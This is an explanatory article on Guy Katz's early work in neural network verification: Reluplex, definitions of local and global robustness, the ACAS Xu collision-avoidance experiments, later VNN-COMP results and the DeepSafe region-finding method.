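# Guy Katz's early proofs of neural network robustness: local robustness, DeepSafe and the case against relying on attack tests

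## Adversarial examples and how a verifier can rule them out

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. Guy Katz, one of its early contributors, completed his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in 2015 and was a postdoctoral researcher with Clark Barrett at Stanford University before joining the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2018. At Stanford, he and his colleagues built Reluplex, a program that could prove that small changes to an input would not change the answer of a network with several hundred units.

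Adversarial examples motivate this work. These are inputs that a network misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from inputs it classifies correctly. Researchers described the effect in 2013. In an image classifier, a change too faint for a person to notice can move a picture into a different class. In his summer-school lectures, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) gave the example of an adversary who turns a stop sign into a sign for entering a highway, and also listed natural malformations of the input as a danger.

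Engineers usually look for such inputs by attacking the network. An attack algorithm starts from a correctly classified input and searches nearby for a mistake. If it finds one, that proves the network is vulnerable, because anyone can run the altered input through the network and see the wrong label. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the neighbourhood of an input contains infinitely many points, an attack checks only finitely many of them, and a better attack may check others. Katz described a familiar pattern in which developers harden a network against existing attacks and then a new attack breaks the defence. A verifier covers the whole neighbourhood at once but needs far more computation.

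### The property to prove

Researchers mostly use three distances to measure how "slightly" an input has changed. Suppose that pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that three pixels of an image change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The L1 distance is the sum of the changes, 0.5. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04, which is 0.3. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.2. An attacker can shift every pixel a little at the same time under an L∞ limit, but must choose between one visible change and many minute ones under an L1 limit of the same size.

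The networks in Katz's early work consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. In these networks the activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and outputs that input. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. It is a linear function in either state. A classifier built this way has one output score per label, and its answer is normally the label with the highest score.

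Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use a definition that was already common. Write N(x) for the label that network N assigns to input x. Then N is δ-locally-robust at a chosen input x₀ if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

A network is locally robust at x₀ if every input within distance δ of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. The label doesn't have to be correct, so a network that mislabels x₀ can still be robust there, and will then be wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A proof of robustness at x₀ applies only to inputs within δ of x₀.

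A verifier works on the negation of this statement. It takes a description of the neighbourhood and of the bad outcome, in which some other label scores at least as high as N(x₀), and searches for an input that fits both. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists, which proves that the network is robust in that neighbourhood.

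The neighbourhood is easiest to describe under L∞, where it is a box in which each coordinate of x lies within δ of the same coordinate of x₀. The L1 distance requires absolute values, which ReLUs can express because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The L2 distance involves squares, which linear constraints and ReLUs cannot express exactly.

A verifier is sound if its answers are never wrong, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. An attack is partly sound, since any adversarial example it returns is genuine, but it can never return UNSAT. Katz divided verifiers into those that are both sound and complete and those that are sound but may reply "don't know", which lets them handle larger networks. His rule of thumb in mid-2018 was that complete methods could handle hundreds to thousands of units, and incomplete ones thousands to tens of thousands.

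### Why proof is hard

If the state of every ReLU were fixed, verification would be easy, because each ReLU would be a linear function and standard software solves systems of linear constraints quickly. But each ReLU has two possible states, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations, each a separate linear problem. Ten ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases. The networks in the aircraft collision-avoidance prototype that Katz's group later studied have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

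*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that the problem is NP-complete, which is a reason to doubt that there is a general shortcut that avoids the enumeration. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently. The argument starts from 3-SAT, the classic NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations.

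The translation turns a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable x becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps the value at exactly 1 even when two or three terms are true. The output of the network adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether it can equal the total number of clauses. It can do so only if the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

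The printed proof has gaps, but the result still holds. Inputs to a network are real numbers, so Katz and colleagues added a gadget of two ReLUs meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but as written it also admits an input of 0.5. The other half of the proof, which places the problem in NP, works by guessing an input and checking it. As *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out, guessing a real number does not work without a limit on the length of its representation. An earlier version of the same research, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), repairs both halves. Its proof guesses the states of the ReLUs instead of the input values, and the paper also shows that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer.

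Verification is still NP-complete, but OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, would have implied that verification takes exponential time in the worst case. Its refutation does not lead to a faster verifier. The new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives, not to NP problems in general, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

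### How Reluplex works

Even when a problem is hard in the worst case, a method can do well on the cases people care about. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations while keeping every variable within its lower and upper bounds.

Simplex begins with a trial value for every variable, usually zero, and corrects violations one by one. The equations express some variables, called "basic", in terms of the others, called "non-basic", which the procedure may change directly. An update changes a non-basic variable and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it. If a basic variable is out of bounds, a pivot rearranges one equation to swap it with a non-basic variable, and an update can then change it. If no other variable can move within its own bounds to help bring the basic variable back, the constraints have no solution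 and the answer is UNSAT.

A ReLU does not fit this scheme because it is not linear. Katz and colleagues therefore split every ReLU into two variables: b, the weighted sum from the previous layer, and f, the value passed to the next layer. In the real network, f must equal max(0, b), but Reluplex temporarily allows f to differ from this value, just as simplex allows a variable to be outside its bounds. Without the ReLU constraints, the problem is linear. If this linear problem has no solution, neither does the original, since the ReLUs only add constraints.

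Once every variable is within its bounds, Reluplex looks for ReLU pairs in which f does not equal max(0, b). It can repair such a pair by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to the current value of f. If neither variable can be changed directly, it pivots first. A repair may push another variable out of bounds, so Reluplex goes back to simplex steps and repeats the process. If all the bounds and ReLU constraints hold at once, the current values describe a real run of the network, and the answer is SAT.

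Repairs alone might never terminate, and they would be slow. Much of Reluplex's speed comes from tightening bounds as it runs. It uses the equations to compute the smallest and largest values a weighted sum can take, given the bounds on the variables in it. If the lower bound on b is positive, the ReLU is active in every solution, and f = b becomes an ordinary linear equation. If the upper bound on b is negative, the ReLU is inactive and f = 0. In both cases the ReLU is fixed and never needs a case split. Local robustness suits this method well because a small δ confines the inputs to a narrow box, which gives tight bounds. Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex can then fix many ReLUs.

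Reluplex splits a pair only as a last resort. The original implementation did so after working on the pair five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. A split creates two subproblems, one with b at least zero and the other with b at most zero. A solution to either one solves the original problem, which is UNSAT only if both subproblems are. The program backtracks when some variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, and it may be able to undo several splits at once. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction stems from the fifth, it can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth without exploring their alternatives.

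The procedure always finishes because the number of ReLUs is finite, though in the worst case it must carry out the full enumeration. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound and complete as a mathematical procedure, but their proof does not cover the rounding errors in their floating-point implementation.

### A worked example

The *Reluplex* paper introduces its steps on a toy network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The equations b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the ReLUs of b₁ and b₂, make the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. (The paper says the output equals the input, which is true on its example's range of 0 to 1.) The robustness question that follows is an illustration and does not come from the paper. An input counts as "far" if its output exceeds 0.5 and "near" otherwise. At x₀ = 0.8 the output is 0.8, so the label is "far". The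 verifier must look for an input within δ of 0.8 whose output is 0.5 or less.

With δ = 0.2, x lies between 0.6 and 1. The first ReLU's input is between 0.6 and 1, so it is active, and the second's is between −1 and −0.6, so it is inactive. Because both are fixed, the verifier doesn't need to split into cases. The output y equals x, so it is at least 0.6. This contradicts the requirement that y be at most 0.5, so the answer is UNSAT and the network is robust at this distance.

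With δ = 0.4, x lies between 0.4 and 1.2. The bounds still fix both ReLUs, but inputs from 0.4 to 0.5 produce an output of at most 0.5, so robustness fails. The run below leaves out bound tightening to show how the repairs lead to a counterexample. The rules permit any update that brings x within its bounds, and this run moves x to 0.45.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
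| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x is below 0.4 |
| Update x | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b₁ should equal x, and b₂ should equal −x |
| Pivot and update twice | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | f₁ should equal max(0, b₁) |
| Repair the first ReLU | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | y should equal f₁ + f₂ |
| Pivot and update | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | nothing |

The answer is SAT, with 0.45 as the counterexample. This input is 0.35 away from 0.8, and the network labels it "near". The closest input to 0.8 that is not labeled "far" is 0.5, so the network is robust at 0.8 for every δ below 0.3. A verifier can narrow down that limit by testing values of δ and halving the remaining interval each time.

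With δ = 1, x lies between −0.2 and 1.8. Requiring y to be at most 0.5 lowers the upper limit on x to 0.5, but each ReLU can still receive a positive or a negative value, so the bounds alone no longer settle the state of either one. Enumerating the states would produce four linear problems. With only the first ReLU active, x can range from 0 to 0.5; with only the second active, from −0.2 to 0; and with both active or both inactive, x can only be 0. Reluplex needs none of these problems for this query, because its starting point of all zeros already satisfies every constraint. The input x = 0 is within the box, and its output of 0 gives the label "near".

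## Proving local robustness for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Katz and his colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from aviation. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, which is designed to prevent mid-air collisions. Engineers have been working on a new system, ACAS X. Its variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, recommends left or right turns. Development of ACAS Xu centred on a lookup table that maps sensor readings to recommendations, called advisories. The table takes up more than 2GB, a concern for certified avionics hardware, so a team that included Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of Katz's co-authors, explored neural networks as a replacement. Their prototype needs less than 3MB.

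Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers chose a fixed set of values for the last two and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

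Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In the *Reluplex* paper, Katz and colleagues argued that these were not enough to rule out faults in the networks. The networks take continuous inputs, so simulations, like failed attacks, leave infinitely many inputs untested.

### Ten safety properties

Most of the evaluation concerned properties specific to collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues formulated ten, numbered φ1 to φ10, and used Reluplex to check each on between 1 and 45 networks.

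| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| φ1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Proof for 41, timeout for 4 |
| φ2: under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexample for 35 |
| φ3 and φ4: if the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proof for all |
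| φ7: if the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| φ8: if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the new one is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10: the advisories are consistent in one particular region | 1 each | Proof for all |

Katz gave a simpler account in the Weizmann Institute's *The Human Test for Computer-Written Code* (July 2017), saying that every property the team tested had held "except for one, which was later fixed". The exception was presumably φ8. Its counterexample showed that the network differed from the lookup table, a discrepancy simulations had also found, and the team planned to retrain the network.

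The full results are more mixed. Reluplex completely proved six of the ten properties. Across all 171 combinations of property and network, it produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts, which leave the question open. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 counterexamples to φ2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, a network may keep recommending it even when the intruder is far away. This explanation is reasonable, but a verifier can only check the property that people give it, and here the team revised its view of what the networks should do after seeing the result.

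The proofs are also limited to the network's advisories. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following the advisories would avoid the intruder.

Even so, general-purpose tools could not have produced these results. Reluplex solved all eight of a set of simple queries that each had a solution, taking at most 93 seconds per query. Gurobi, the best of the five other solvers tested, found three solutions within the four-hour limit. It was fast when it did not have to split into cases and timed out whenever it did.

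### The first robustness tests

Katz and colleagues then tested local robustness on one of the 45 networks. They picked five arbitrary inputs and five values of δ, measured distance by the L∞ norm, and used Reluplex to check whether the advisory could change within δ of each input. The table gives the results for three of the inputs.

| Point | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
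|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robust, 57 s | Robust, 609 s | Not robust, 24 s | Not robust, 239 s | Not robust, 135 s |
| 3 | Robust, 1 s | Robust, 53 s | Robust, 99 s | Robust, 436 s | Robust, 863 s |
| 5 | Robust, 6 s | Robust, 221 s | Robust, 1,331 s | Robust, 4,344 s | Robust, 14,560 s |

Point 2 was also robust at every distance. At point 4, robustness ends somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05, as it does at point 1.

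At point 5, a tenfold increase in δ made the proof about 2,400 times slower, from 6 seconds to roughly four hours. This is probably because a wider box gives looser bounds, which leave more ReLUs unfixed. In the worst case, eleven more unfixed ReLUs multiply the number of cases by 2,048. In practice the number grows much more slowly, because each split also tightens the bounds on other ReLUs. In Katz and colleagues' experiments on the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the rest.

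For point 1, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example at δ = 0.05 but 609 seconds to prove that there was none at δ = 0.025, although the second box is smaller. Reluplex can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but to prove that there is none it has to rule out every case.

The network's safety is hard to judge from these results. For two of the five points, the advisory changes within a distance of 0.05, but this is not a fault if the points lie close to where the advisory should change. Five points also cannot represent the whole input space.

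### Local, global and hybrid robustness

Katz and colleagues took up both difficulties in September 2017 in the workshop paper *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They valued robustness because it is a ready-made specification. Experts who know the system have to write properties such as φ1 to φ10, but any network should avoid large jumps in output when its input changes slightly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), which Katz co-wrote, adds that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, since the definition also covers inputs outside the data set.

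The workshop paper describes two limitations of local robustness. First, a proof covers a single neighbourhood and may not hold at unchecked points. Testing randomly drawn points reduces this problem but does not remove it. Second, someone has to choose an acceptable δ for every point. Deep inside a region that should have one label, δ ought to be large, while near a boundary between two labels even a tiny δ may be fine. In the earlier toy network, which outputs |x| and has its boundary between "near" and "far" at 0.5, the input 0.51 is robust only for δ below 0.01, even though the network is behaving correctly.

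The proposed remedy was global robustness, which compares scores instead of labels. Write C(N, x, ℓ) for the score that network N gives to label ℓ on input x. Then N is (δ, ε)-globally-robust in a region D if

∀x₁, x₂ ∈ D: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ ⇒ ∀ℓ: |C(N, x₁, ℓ) − C(N, x₂, ℓ)| < ε

In words, any two inputs in D that are within δ of each other must get scores that differ by less than ε for every label. The same δ and ε apply throughout D, which may be the entire input space. The label can still change at a boundary if the scores change gradually. The toy network meets this condition everywhere for any ε greater than δ, because |x| never changes by more than x does.

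To check global robustness, Reluplex needs two copies of the network, N₁ and N₂, with identical weights. The first receives x₁ and the second x₂. The query requires the two inputs to be within δ of each other and asks whether the copies' scores for some label can differ by ε or more:

∃ℓ: |C(N₁, x₁, ℓ) − C(N₂, x₂, ℓ)| ≥ ε

An UNSAT result proves global robustness. This is much harder than proving local robustness because the second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, to 600 for an ACAS Xu network. Also, x₁ can be anywhere in D, so the bounds are loose and fix fewer ReLUs. Katz and colleagues reported that their implementation could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. The ACAS Xu networks were therefore too large for a proof of global robustness, the definition the team preferred.

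They settled on a compromise. A network is (δ, ε)-locally-robust at x₀ if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ ∀ℓ: |C(N, x, ℓ) − C(N, x₀, ℓ)| < ε

This definition keeps the score comparison from the global definition but fixes one of the two inputs at x₀. Because a single run of the network gives the scores at x₀ as constants, the query needs only one copy of the network. The small box around x₀ again fixes many ReLUs as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues considered this definition better than plain local robustness because it also makes sense near a decision boundary.

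A successful proof guarantees that the label stays the same only if the winning score at x₀ is better than every other score by at least 2ε. Each score changes by less than ε, so the gap between two scores cannot shrink by as much as 2ε. With a smaller lead, the advisory might change. This may be harmless for collision avoidance when two advisories are almost equally good, but someone still has to decide how large a difference in score matters.

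The team tried the compromise on five arbitrary points of one ACAS Xu network, with δ fixed at 0.018. They ran each test in sequence and again in parallel on five machines. The times below are in seconds, with the sequential run first.

| Point | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not robust (5 / 5) | Not robust (7,548 / 785) | Robust (38,161 / 9,145) |
| 2 | Robust (1,272 / 277) | Robust (989 / 248) | Robust (747 / 191) |
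| 3 | Robust (460 / 103) | Robust (480 / 134) | Robust (400 / 93) |
| 4 | Not robust (17 / 17) | Robust (774 / 249) | Robust (512 / 132) |
| 5 | Robust (1,479 / 333) | Robust (1,115 / 259) | Robust (934 / 230) |

Near point 1, some score can change by at least 0.02, but none can change by 0.03. Reluplex took 5 seconds to find a change of 0.01 and more than ten and a half hours to rule out one of 0.03. Using five machines cut the longer time to about two and a half hours. None of the other proofs took longer than 25 minutes, even when run sequentially, so the time a proof takes depends heavily on the point as well as on the network.

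The query can run in parallel because it splits into separate parts for the different advisories. At point 1 with ε = 0.02, five machines were almost ten times as fast as one. A speedup of more than five times can happen when a counterexample exists, because the search ends as soon as any machine finds it, while a sequential run may have to finish other parts first.

The compromise did not solve the problem of coverage. Katz and colleagues left open how to choose the points to test and the values of δ and ε, though they thought the same two values might work for all points. They hoped for automatic methods that would account for the distribution of the training data. DeepSafe, Katz's next project on robustness, chose its regions automatically.

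### Later work on the definitions

Other researchers had meanwhile introduced their own definitions of robustness. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya, Katz and colleagues (2022) observed that there were now many definitions, some only implicit, and that no one had compared them systematically. They proposed general principles for evaluating robustness as a mathematical property during training and verification and after deployment, and applied them in a case study. The differences between definitions matter because engineers may train a network for one kind of robustness and then try to prove another.

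*Vehicle* (2022), a paper on connecting verifiers to interactive theorem provers, lists four kinds of robustness that researchers had studied: classification, standard, Lipschitz and approximate classification. Classification robustness, like the 2017 local definition, concerns the label. Lipschitz robustness limits the change in output to at most a constant L times the change in input. If this holds for every score and every pair of inputs in a region, the network also meets the 2017 global definition there, for any δ and any ε greater than Lδ.

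### The scale of proofs in 2026

Verifiers have become far faster since 2017. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them on shared problems, which still include the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported the results of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the ten safety properties, not the robustness tests. It checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, each limited to 116 seconds.

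Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 queries, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. Each produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. If the published results follow the numbering of the properties, φ7 is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. PyRAT finished most queries in under three seconds, whereas Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours for each of its 41 proofs of φ1. Hardware accounts for some of the difference, since all three tools ran on machines with a modern graphics processor.

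α,β-CROWN won the competition overall, as it had the year before according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its main method is linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, so that its state is open. The output then lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line az, for any slope a from 0 to 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, it lies between az and (z + 1)/2. By combining such lines layer by layer, the program obtains linear bounds on the final scores. If these bounds already exclude a violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program splits the problem into cases, for instance by the state of one ReLU, as Reluplex does, and computes new bounds for each.

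These bounds take little computation, and a graphics processor can calculate them efficiently. The "α" refers to adjusting the slopes to tighten the bounds, and the "β" to building the splits into the bounds. Vibecheck, which came second, uses similar techniques. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants), over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved the network robust in all 18 queries, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, many more ReLUs are likely to stay fixed, so a network's size is a poor guide to how difficult a proof will be.

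Even the best tools can still fail to decide robustness queries on much smaller networks. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used six image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to make robustness provable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided, about 5%. For one network, the share was over 14%.

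Global robustness has received less attention in the competition. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network, as the two-copy query does. A new version can, and the organisers used it for 50 queries on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that a larger input gives a larger output. Four tools solved all 50 and found a counterexample in every case.

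## DeepSafe: proving whole regions safe instead of single points

Katz and colleagues had left open how to choose the points and distances for local robustness tests. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that uses labelled data to choose both. Katz and Barrett developed it with Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu of Carnegie Mellon University and NASA's Ames Research Center.

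DeepSafe assumes that if many inputs with the same label lie close together, the inputs between them probably have that label too. It finds such groups, draws a ball around each one, and uses a verifier to check whether the network assigns the shared label to every point in the ball. Logically, this is still a local robustness query about a single point, the centre of the ball, but the centre is now the average of many labelled inputs, and the radius depends on how far they spread.

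### From labelled data to a query

DeepSafe groups the inputs with a modified version of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Ordinary k-means starts from k random centres, assigns every input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It ignores labels, so a cluster can contain inputs with different labels. DeepSafe first runs k-means with k set to the number of labels in the data. If a cluster contains several labels, it runs k-means again on that cluster, with k set to the number of labels inside it, and continues until every cluster has a single label. The paper's toy example is a set of stars and circles. Ordinary k-means produces two mixed clusters, and DeepSafe's version splits them into three clusters of stars and two of circles.

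DeepSafe sets the radius r of the ball around each cluster to the average distance of the cluster's members from its centre. A ball that reached the farthest member would include sparse areas near the edge where the true label might differ. The smaller radius also reduces overlaps between clusters with different labels.

Next, DeepSafe ranks the clusters by density, defined as n/r for a cluster of n inputs and radius r, and drops the sparse ones. Gopinath and colleagues expected a network to be most reliable where many examples lie close together. But n/r is a crude measure, because doubling both n and r leaves it unchanged, even though in five dimensions the larger ball has 32 times the volume and so a sixteenth as many inputs per unit of volume.

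For a cluster with centre cen and label l, the verifier receives one query for each wrong label l′:

∃x: ‖x − cen‖ ≤ r ∧ score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l)

The verifier checks whether some input in the ball gives l′ a score at least as high as that of l. (For ACAS Xu, where the lowest score wins, the comparison is reversed.) UNSAT proves that l beats l′ throughout the ball. If the verifier returns UNSAT for every wrong label, the ball is a safe region. SAT comes with a counterexample, but the network's answer there need not be l′, because a third label may beat both.

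Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex as the verifier. It usually finds counterexamples faster than proofs, so DeepSafe starts with the most likely wrong label at the centre and works down to the least likely. The small balls keep the bounds tight. The queries are independent, so different machines can work on different clusters and labels.

Checking one wrong label at a time also makes partial results useful. A network has targeted robustness in a region if it never mistakes an input there for one particular wrong label. Gopinath and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that classifies traffic lights. Mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable, but the car should never mistake red for green, so a proof that rules out the second error is valuable even in a region where the network sometimes makes the first.

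The last step requires a person. Someone who knows the application examines each counterexample and decides whether the network's answer is really wrong.

### The collision-avoidance test

Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepSafe on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 2,662,704 labelled inputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) explains that experts listed important values for each input quantity, and the researchers took every combination. They ran the network on these inputs and verified its advisories. Because the labels were the network's own outputs, this verification was important. The inputs formed a grid, so the density of a cluster partly reflects how closely the experts spaced their values.

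Clustering by L2 distance produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with a single input. Reluplex ran for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proof against every wrong label | 18 |
| Proof against some wrong labels, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| Timeout on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample | 6 |

These figures add up to 36, and the 2017 paper does not account for the other four clusters. Păsăreanu and colleagues later reported higher totals for ACAS Xu, with 125 completely safe regions and 52 that were safe against particular labels. They did not say how many regions they had checked, so the success rate and what happened to the four missing clusters remain unclear.

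One of the later guarantees is that, with inputs scaled to a common range, the network advises "clear of conflict" everywhere within an L1 distance of 0.28 from the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). Within this region, one input can change by up to 0.28 if the other four stay fixed, but if all five change equally, each can change by at most 0.056.

Gopinath and colleagues showed the counterexamples from the six remaining clusters to the networks' developers, who suggested a stricter test. A counterexample should have the same intruder heading and the same speeds for both aircraft as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly, so that only the distance and direction to the intruder vary. The team then repeated the query on two slices of each cluster, one with the three quantities fixed at their values at the centre and the other with them fixed at the cluster's most common combination.

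Two clusters had no counterexample in either slice. This does not make them safe regions, because their original counterexamples lie outside the slices. In the other four, Reluplex found errors that met the developers' condition, such as a strong left turn where the cluster's label was a strong right. The experts agreed that these were valid adversarial examples but considered them borderline cases of little interest.

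### Handwritten digits

DeepSafe did much worse on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. L1 clustering grouped its 60,000 training images, each with 784 pixels, into 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with just one. Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest clusters, again with a limit of 12 hours each.

In eight of the ten regions, Reluplex found a counterexample for all nine wrong digits. In the two densest, it found one for every wrong digit except the least likely. So 88 of the 90 queries produced an input for which a wrong digit scored at least as high as the right one. The researchers converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. In three printed examples, the network read a 1 as an 8, a 4 and a 3, respectively.

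Gopinath and colleagues were not surprised, because MNIST networks were known to be easy to fool. The size of the regions probably contributed too. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far each MNIST test image is from its nearest neighbour. Even the closest pair had an L∞ distance of 0.33, far larger than the changes that robustness tests usually allow. A ball whose radius is based on the spread of several images therefore leaves a lot of room for adversarial examples.

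### What a safe region guarantees

DeepSafe proves that the network gives the cluster's label to every input in a safe region. The published version (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a guarantee of correct classification, but that holds only if every input in the region truly has that label, which the 2017 paper states as a hypothesis. It argues that clusters are small and dense, so their labels should be reliable close to known inputs, though irrelevant features in the data can make them less reliable.

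If the hypothesis is false, a counterexample may be an input that ought to have a different label, and expert review can catch this. An error is harder to notice when the data represent a region poorly, because the cluster's label may match the network's output and still be wrong for part of the region. The verifier then returns UNSAT, leaving no counterexample to review. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. Domain experts did confirm the 18 safe regions in the ACAS Xu test, but their confirmation is a human judgement and not part of the proof.

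Coverage is the larger problem. The 2018 abstract describes DeepSafe as a way to assess a network's "overall robustness", but the 18 safe clusters are about 0.25% of the 7,100. The 40 clusters the team chose were the densest, where it expected the network to do well, so their success rate may not apply to the rest. Checking all 7,100 at 12 hours each would take almost ten years on one machine, although many machines could share the work. Even checking every cluster would leave gaps between the balls, particularly near the boundaries between labels.

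The regions that Reluplex checked were also smaller than the clusters suggest. The team built the ACAS Xu clusters with the L2 distance, which Reluplex cannot express, so they ran the queries with the L1 distance and the same radius. The 2017 paper justifies this by stating that the L1 distance is never larger than the L2 distance, when in fact it is never smaller. The paper's conclusion still holds, because any input within L1 distance r of the centre is also within L2 distance r, so every counterexample belongs to the cluster's region.

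A proof, however, covers only the L1 ball. The paper acknowledges that part of the cluster goes unchecked but does not say how much. The standard volume formulas for five dimensions give the answer:

- L1 ball: (32/120) r⁵ ≈ 0.27 r⁵
- L2 ball: (8π²/15) r⁵ ≈ 5.26 r⁵

The checked part is therefore only about 5% of the L2 ball, and it can exclude many of the inputs that formed the cluster. If an input differs from the centre equally in all five quantities, its L1 distance is √5 times its L2 distance. It falls inside the checked ball only if its L2 distance is less than about 0.45r, while the cluster's members are at distance r on average. The MNIST test does not have this problem because it used L1 for both steps.

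Reluplex also limited the method to networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. Gopinath and colleagues pointed out that DeepSafe could use other verifiers, including ones that support the L2 distance directly.

### Safe regions as run-time guards

Incomplete coverage matters less if the system can check whether a guarantee applies to a given input. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed treating each safe region as a contract that the network returns the stated label for any input within radius r of the centre. At run time, a guard checks each input and triggers a fail-safe action if it lies outside every safe region.

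They illustrated this with a car that must brake at a red light. One proof shows that the car stops within three seconds once the network reports red. The region contracts show which images the network reports as red. Together they prove that the car stops in time for those images, without verifying the car and the network as a single system. The approach is practical only if most real inputs fall inside safe regions, since otherwise the car would keep resorting to its fail-safe.

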